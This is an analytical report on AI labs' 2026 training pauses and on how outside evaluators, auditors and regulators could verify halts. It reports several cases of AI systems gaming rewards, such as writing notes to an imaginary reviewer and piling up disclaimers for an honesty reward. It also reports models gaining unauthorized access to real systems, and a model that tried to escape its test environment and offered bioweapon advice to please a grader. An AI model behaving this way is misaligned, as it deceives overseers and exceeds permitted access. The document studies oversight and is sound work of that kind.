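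OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If staff then use their full 30 minutes, a model could have up to an hour before anyone stops it, and a capable hacking agent can do a lot in that time. Still, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is where most safety frameworks have been weakest. It applies to single activities rather than to the development of a model, and OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts how often staff had used it.

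### Anthropic's less public halts

Anthropic had very probably stopped part of its own training by the middle of August, although OpenAI looked like the more cautious company at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic disclosed the stop at the end of the month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), along with two earlier episodes that outsiders had not known about.

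The first was in February, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models, for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalizing the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults. Repaired environments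 had to pass a new review before being used in another run.

This was a freeze on changes rather than a pause in training, and Anthropic did not report that any run stopped because of it. It still restricted teams whose work was to add new environments. Around the same time, product teams stopped developing most new features so that staff could work on security.

The third episode began when OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. It found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute then reported a fourth incident from its own testing. Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking ability, and briefly paused its internal ones. For several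 weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments to train unreleased models. By August 31, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

One developer's accident therefore led another to pause related work, because OpenAI published what had gone wrong. GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed a similar response, but the two developers had no agreement between them.

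Anthropic also admitted that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A halting rule would be of little use at a real trigger if reviewers tended to dismiss warnings in the same way. Anthropic said it was tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning.

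### The November package

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had not yet begun training the model it delayed, but some reports mistook this for a delay to a finished product. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opened by describing a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, and Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) used similar wording. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of other new frontier models because the classifiers that block misuse were not yet good enough for them. It had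 also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The limit on employees' use also reduces the risk of accidents inside the company. Amodei gave no figures for the revenue or research time lost to either restriction.

The fourth measure is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Of everything the two companies did in 2026, this is the closest to a pause at the automated-research threshold, because the company holds off on using a tool that could speed up its own work. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic is trying alone is therefore 16% to 23% as long as the one he thinks everyone should have to accept, which gives a rough idea of how much its willingness depends on its rivals.

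Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff in recent months. These transfers could keep slowing the company after the delay ends.

The November delay is more informative than the summer pauses in one respect, because no incident prompted it. Almost any company would stop to repair its systems after a break-in, whereas Anthropic could have carried on in November without much immediate embarrassment. But because no trigger forced the decision, the company was also free to choose a convenient moment.

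*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, where a reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be about to use the time and computing power for later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure might deter an outright lie, but whistleblowing would do less to reveal a real pause that came when the company had plenty of other uses for its chips.

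Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The January decision will be a better test than the announcement, because by then the company will have given up six weeks and its rivals will have had time to respond. Anyone using it as a test should write down now what Anthropic said it needed to improve, and compare that with the reasons it gives for restarting.

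### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing the full six weeks would use up almost half of that lead.

Faster progress strengthens his argument. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without progress would set the company back as far as twelve weeks would have in 2025.

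But Anthropic kept making progress during the six-week delay in pretraining. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect might be so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can run experiments, improve their methods and continue training existing models, then begin the postponed run with better plans than they had in November.

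The waiting period does better in the same model, even though it is shorter. The project estimates that if Anthropic applied the 14-day wait to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

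The comparison makes the waiting period look somewhat better than it is, because it treats the period as a rule that Anthropic would follow many times, while the delay happens only once. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, which it could end after one or two models. Lifland also thinks a first attempt would be useful practice. The company would have to define when a model is finished, stop its researchers from using it, and find out what they do instead. Those skills would be useful in a much longer pause.

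The two views are partly about different questions. Amodei was writing about how far a company falls behind its competitors, while the AI Futures Project estimated how much time the rest of the world gains. A company could give up a lot of sales to delay a danger by a few days. But if Anthropic's research barely slowed, its sacrifice may have been small too, which would make the delay weaker evidence of willingness. On the earlier assumptions about how long a developer would hold out, 42 days of full sacrifice would raise the chance that it would accept a 180-day pause from 25% to about 54%, while two or three days would raise it only to 28–30%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and nobody outside Anthropic can narrow it down without knowing how the company used its chips and researchers during the delay.

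The cost of OpenAI's summer pauses is also hard to estimate. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, so the added expense is a smaller share of its whole computing budget.

Investors did not seem to think the November delay would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, and closed 15.9% higher. One day's price is weak evidence, because other news about Anthropic was circulating, including rumors that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. Still, if investors reward a short delay, even a developer unwilling to make real sacrifices has a good reason to announce one.

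### Other reasons to stop

Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. There were at least four such pressures in 2026.

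#### Public alarm

In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post drew 159 million views. Within days, the chief executives of both companies called for a slowdown. By November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company facing that much criticism would have welcomed good news about safety.

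Public alarm explains some halts much better than others. OpenAI's summer pauses came before Coxon's resignation, but not before the bad publicity over Hugging Face. Anthropic's rollback in February and freeze in April came earlier still. The company kept quiet about both until the end of August, so it can't have made those decisions mainly to impress the public.

#### Share offerings

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced its pause. The planned offering could have led OpenAI to slow down to reassure investors that its models would not cause an expensive disaster, or to speed up to show them growth. In September, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its offering. This makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI paused in August to attract investors, though it may not have expected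 the delay when it paused.

Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion on November 19, eleven days before Amodei published his essay. He wrote only that the company had "recently" decided on the delay, so it is hard to tell whether it decided before or after the sale. Either way, Anthropic had far more cash than a month earlier, which made it better able to pause and made the six-week delay less of a sacrifice than it would have been for a company short of money.

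#### Regulation

Amodei was open about the political purpose of the November package. He presented Anthropic's actions as showing its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to put into law, including a power to block training until safeguards catch up. The delay was due to last until January, when a new Democratic majority would take over. Its leader in the House had said that AI regulation would be a top priority. One reader of the LessWrong post found the timing suspicious.

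Even if the delay had a political motive, it is still useful evidence. A company that lobbies for a law requiring it to pause alongside its rivals may well be willing to pause under those conditions. CyberScoop interpreted the delay as Amodei's attempt to nudge other developers toward a larger halt, and thought he would not let Anthropic pause while competitors overtook it. That interpretation closely fits the company's written policy. The delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if Congress passed nothing and the other companies ignored its example.

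#### Engineering need

The April freeze has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic's training software had become messy, its review process could not keep up, and faulty tasks were producing worse models. Any well-run company might stop to repair its tools. OpenAI likewise had to fix systems that had let its agents escape, if only to avoid another break-in and the lawsuits that might follow.

The repairs also mattered for safety. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments in which it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Fixing such environments both improves the product and reduces the danger, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if those goals conflicted.

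Every halt in 2026 had a strong possible explanation other than a willingness to pause. Engineering need explains the spring and summer repairs well, and publicity and politics could explain the November delay. But neither explanation covers every case, since one delay followed no incident and Anthropic kept some of its decisions private. An observer can still learn something from the same company stopping work under such different pressures, although none of the halts required it to give up a decisive lead.

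#### Orders from a government

When Anthropic withdrew a model because of US export controls, it showed only that it was able to do so. A developer unwilling to pause by choice would probably have complied too, since the penalties for breaking such a rule would be severe. Outsiders could learn more about Anthropic's ability to pause from how quickly it cut off access and whether any customers kept it.

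The Astra delay does not belong in this category. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

### What the companies meant by pacing

OpenAI and Anthropic both described what they were doing as "pacing", a word also used in the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted those tools to be ready and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The petition therefore gives little reason to expect the signers' employers to pause alone.

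The word "pacing" has since taken on broader meanings. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. Anthropic uses the word in a similar sense for the industry as a whole, but within a company it uses it for any series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The November delay amounts to two or three days of pacing by the first definition. Anthropic's company-level definition also covers throwing away three days of training in February.

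Anthropic wants pacing across the industry to be "legible and verifiable", but the halts of 2026 were neither. OpenAI has not given exact dates for its two-week pause, outsiders learned about the April freeze four months late, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay after it had begun. Nobody could have predicted from a published rule when any of these halts would end.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more predictable method in November. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities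 for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures.

An agreed limit would make a developer's willingness to pause much easier to observe, because the developer would no longer decide whether it had reached a trigger, and outsiders would know in advance when it should stop. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss would miss the stage that OpenAI halted in the summer. A company could respect the limit and still make its models more capable by other means.

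Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the number. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think it would be useful as part of a larger set of limits.

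### Which earlier evidence pointed this way?

The pauses and delays of 2026 can't be credited to pause drills, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reported a live drill. In OpenAI's 2023 discussion case, the company stopped training the next model altogether, but in practice it let some jobs continue and put others on hold.

Someone who had relied only on the two companies' halting plans would have been roughly right about OpenAI but too pessimistic about Anthropic. Anthropic delayed a training run for several weeks despite having dropped its general promise to pause.

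Outside forecasts, such as the 13% on Kalshi, were also mostly too pessimistic, as far as anyone can judge. These forecasts combined the chance of a trigger with the chance of a pause, so the errors may come more from how soon forecasters expected a trigger than from how likely they thought the companies were to pause.

Lower-tier activations were the best guide to the form the halts took. With Astra, as in those activations, OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence, built safeguards and then decided for itself that they were good enough. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in the spring, so its decision to hold back other models in the autumn was not very surprising. But nothing in the activations suggested that Anthropic would postpone pretraining without an incident.

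The most relevant evidence about Anthropic was not public until August 31, when Anthropic chose to publish it. Its staff knew by May that the company had discarded three days of training and spent a month repairing its environments while competitors continued. A forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to expect further short halts.

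## Who could run the tests and check the results?

Outsiders learned about almost every halt in 2026 from the company that had ordered it. To check what had stopped, they would have needed records that only the company had.

### What an observer has to see

To confirm a halt, an observer starts with a list of every job that was using the model or its checkpoints when the order went out, and the time each one stopped. The software that assigns jobs to chips normally records this. Checkpoints provide a second check, because engineers label them by training step. If a run stopped at step 60,000 and the first checkpoint after the restart comes from step 71,000, somebody kept training the model during the halt.

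The observer also has to find out what the freed chips were used for next. In the invented example below, a developer announces that it has paused training of its next model, Model A.

| Use of the developer's chips | Week before the pause | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Training Model A | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on Model B, which is slightly smaller | 15% | 30% |
| Experiments with new training methods | 17% | 25% |
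| Generating practice problems for Model A | 0% | 12% |
| Safety tests | 3% | 8% |
| Serving customers | 25% | 25% |

The announcement is true, and safety testing has more than doubled. But the share of chips used to make models more capable has fallen only from 72% to 67%. The developer will also have a stockpile of practice problems for Model A when training resumes, so it will recover some of the lost time.

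An observer who saw only Model A's records would confirm this pause. Detecting the rest would require accounting for all the company's chips and for some work done outside it. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have another company generate training data and send it back, or train on records of its own customers' use. It wants auditors to check that computing listed as customer service is really used to serve customers. Bills from cloud providers would also help. If they show that a company rents 100,000 chips but its records account for only 88,000, the company has to explain how it is using the other 12,000.

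The observer also needs the log showing who requested exemptions, and should look for jobs that ran without an entry in it. Checking whether jobs are correctly labeled as safety research is hard. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will mix the two. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by hiding capabilities research there, because it would pay for work that also benefited its rivals.

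When the company restarts, the observer compares its reasons for restarting with the conditions the company set beforehand. Earlier planning documents are also useful evidence. For example, Anthropic's training schedule from before November could probably settle whether its pretraining delay came at a convenient time.

Anthropic plans to collect some of this evidence for its own purposes. Its July 2026 policy includes a goal called "eyes on everything", which is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. These logs would make a halt much easier to verify if outsiders could read them and the company could not edit them.

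### Who could look?

| Observer | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Complete | None | Complete, including the power to leave things out |
| Employees | Good within their own teams | Limited, since they depend on the company for their pay | Little, apart from protected reports to officials |
| METR and similar evaluators, working from outside | Whatever the developer supplies | High if other people fund them | Depends on the agreement |
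| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays, and may weaken with time | Good for conclusions, weaker for evidence |
| Paid auditors | Set by contract | Weaker, since the developer can replace them | Depends on the contract |
| Governments | Potentially the widest | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Wide, but they often keep findings secret |

Of the possible observers, only governments could insist on access, but the United States has so far relied mostly on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing a finished model does not show whether its developer stopped training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in August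 that the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating models private.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to staff, and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. Someone checking whether a developer had paused would need to do all three. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

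EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR began working at Anthropic in October, with company equipment and workspace. METR had already shown that it would disagree with Anthropic in public. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of newer evidence, but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey response as a "no".

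A later disagreement bears more directly on pausing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15, which would be far too late to affect a decision about a training run.

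The terms have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the same report or redact any of it, although it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement, the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

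A developer can still remove evidence from an outside assessment before it is published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and freely share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the conclusions are METR's own, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

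OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access it judges necessary for the agreed assessment. METR, for example, will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample its checkpoints and monitoring records. Those might well reveal a gap in that run, but not what the company's other chips were doing during it.

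### Can staff talk to evaluators?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

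The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Nobody can judge between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. A developer has good reason to control how employees share its secrets, since sending training details over an insecure channel can do damage even if the recipient is trustworthy. But other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, concerned contact with an evaluator. Whoever is right, some will say less to evaluators. This would make it harder to check whether a developer has paused, because an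 engineer may be the only person who knows that a "safety test" in the exemption log is really something else.

The terms OpenAI later agreed with Apollo leave much of this problem unsolved. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. It cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a halted run continued on another cluster. If Apollo can't find the job in the records it can access and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

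A better agreement would let staff answer an evaluator's questions over an approved channel without first asking a manager, and would forbid the company from punishing them for it. The evaluator could also choose some interviewees at random, so an employee seen talking to the evaluator would not stand out as a critic.

### What current rules require

None of the main arrangements requires a drill.

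| Arrangement | Halting plan | Pause drill | Disclosure of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Not required | Not required | Not required, though evaluators could report a pause |
| White House Accord | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but a developer must follow any halting rule in its framework | Not required | Not required, but a developer must not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk |
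| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No detailed plan, but signatories may proceed only if risks are acceptable | Not required | No general duty |

#### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them too, and give oversight to an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it created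 no legal duties.

The companies later agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

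The standards are not settled yet, so the companies could include a tested ability to halt a training run. An auditor hired to check whether the controls work could also reasonably ask to watch a test halt.

#### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to halt under some condition therefore has a legal reason to keep the promise. But the developer can drop that promise by amending the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

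Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A pause is not an incident, so officials might hear about an accident but not about what the company stopped in response. The ban on misleading statements could be more useful. A company that announced a pause for safety reasons and secretly kept training might break the law, although a company that described pausing one model without mentioning that it was still training another would be harder to catch.

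California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It would not clearly protect a researcher who took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

#### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, comes closer to a pause rule. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take steps such as withholding the model or adding safeguards. The code does not require them to decide who can stop a run, which jobs are exempt or how they would pay for a long halt. Their reports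 to the EU's AI Office must justify decisions to proceed, so regulators will probably see more decisions to proceed than decisions to stop.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to keeping a product off the market than to halting its training. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) noted that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the exemption may also cover much of what happens during a training run.

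Governments may eventually want the power to stop training directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines measures they could prepare for a coordinated halt. Inspectors who could verify such a halt could also verify a voluntary pause.

### Surprise tests need permission

A covert drill needs the company's consent, because an outsider who planted a false alarm in a developer's systems without permission would be breaking in. But the people who would decide on the halt must not know when the drill will happen. The independent board committee that the Accord calls for could approve one drill for some time in the next year and leave the date and scenario to an embedded evaluator. The chief executive would know only that a drill was possible.

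Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team, are well placed to run this kind of drill. They come to work every day, so their presence would not give the test away, unlike the arrival of hospital inspectors. But people who share an office become friendly. After a year, an evaluator might accidentally reveal a test or hesitate to embarrass a colleague, so the evaluating organization should probably rotate its staff.

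Two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already let outsiders try to defeat their safety systems. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. The testers found new weaknesses at both. Those exercises tested software, though, and executives may be less willing to let outsiders test their judgment.

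Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, an executive who believed a false alarm might sell shares or feel obliged to warn investors, so the company's lawyers would want to know about the drill beforehand. Each additional person told makes a leak more likely. If each has a 3% chance of leaking the secret, the overall risk is about 9% with three people and 31% with twelve.

A law could authorize covert tests without the developer's consent, but neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act does. Until a law does, a developer can refuse. A refusal would be much more informative if the developer's competitors had accepted similar drills than if none had.

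### Who should pay the tester?

A firm that reports that a developer is unwilling to pause may lose its next contract with that developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that frightened customers could hurt the rest of its business.

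Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that one client may matter little to the firm, but Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the work, may depend on the contract much more.

Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut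 their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much changing who paid the auditors mattered alone.

AI developers could copy the whole package by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the testers. The main obstacle is that few people know how to do the work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Donations can also fund testers. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for the organization to do without developers' fees.

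### Publishing results without giving away secrets

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Most of what readers need to know about a halt does not fall into either category. An evaluator could report that all but two jobs stopped within 12 hours, that computing for capabilities work fell by 80–90%, and that the company met its written conditions before restarting. Rivals would learn almost nothing about the model from these facts. In the example of Model A, the same kind of report would show that computing for capabilities work fell by only about 7%.

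The developer and the evaluator should agree on these figures before any halt, so that the company cannot declare an embarrassing figure confidential afterwards. METR had a similar problem in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions on a checklist but, according to its review, could not publish the answers. METR now has the right to disclose redactions and to state whether its findings depend on them, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The evaluator could also leave a complete version with a custodian for release after two years, when most of the training details would have lost their commercial value.

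Sometimes the halt itself is sensitive, because news of it could lead rivals to speed up. The evaluator could then inform a government agency immediately and the public after a fixed delay, such as 90 days. The developer should have to accept that delay in advance and have no power to extend it.
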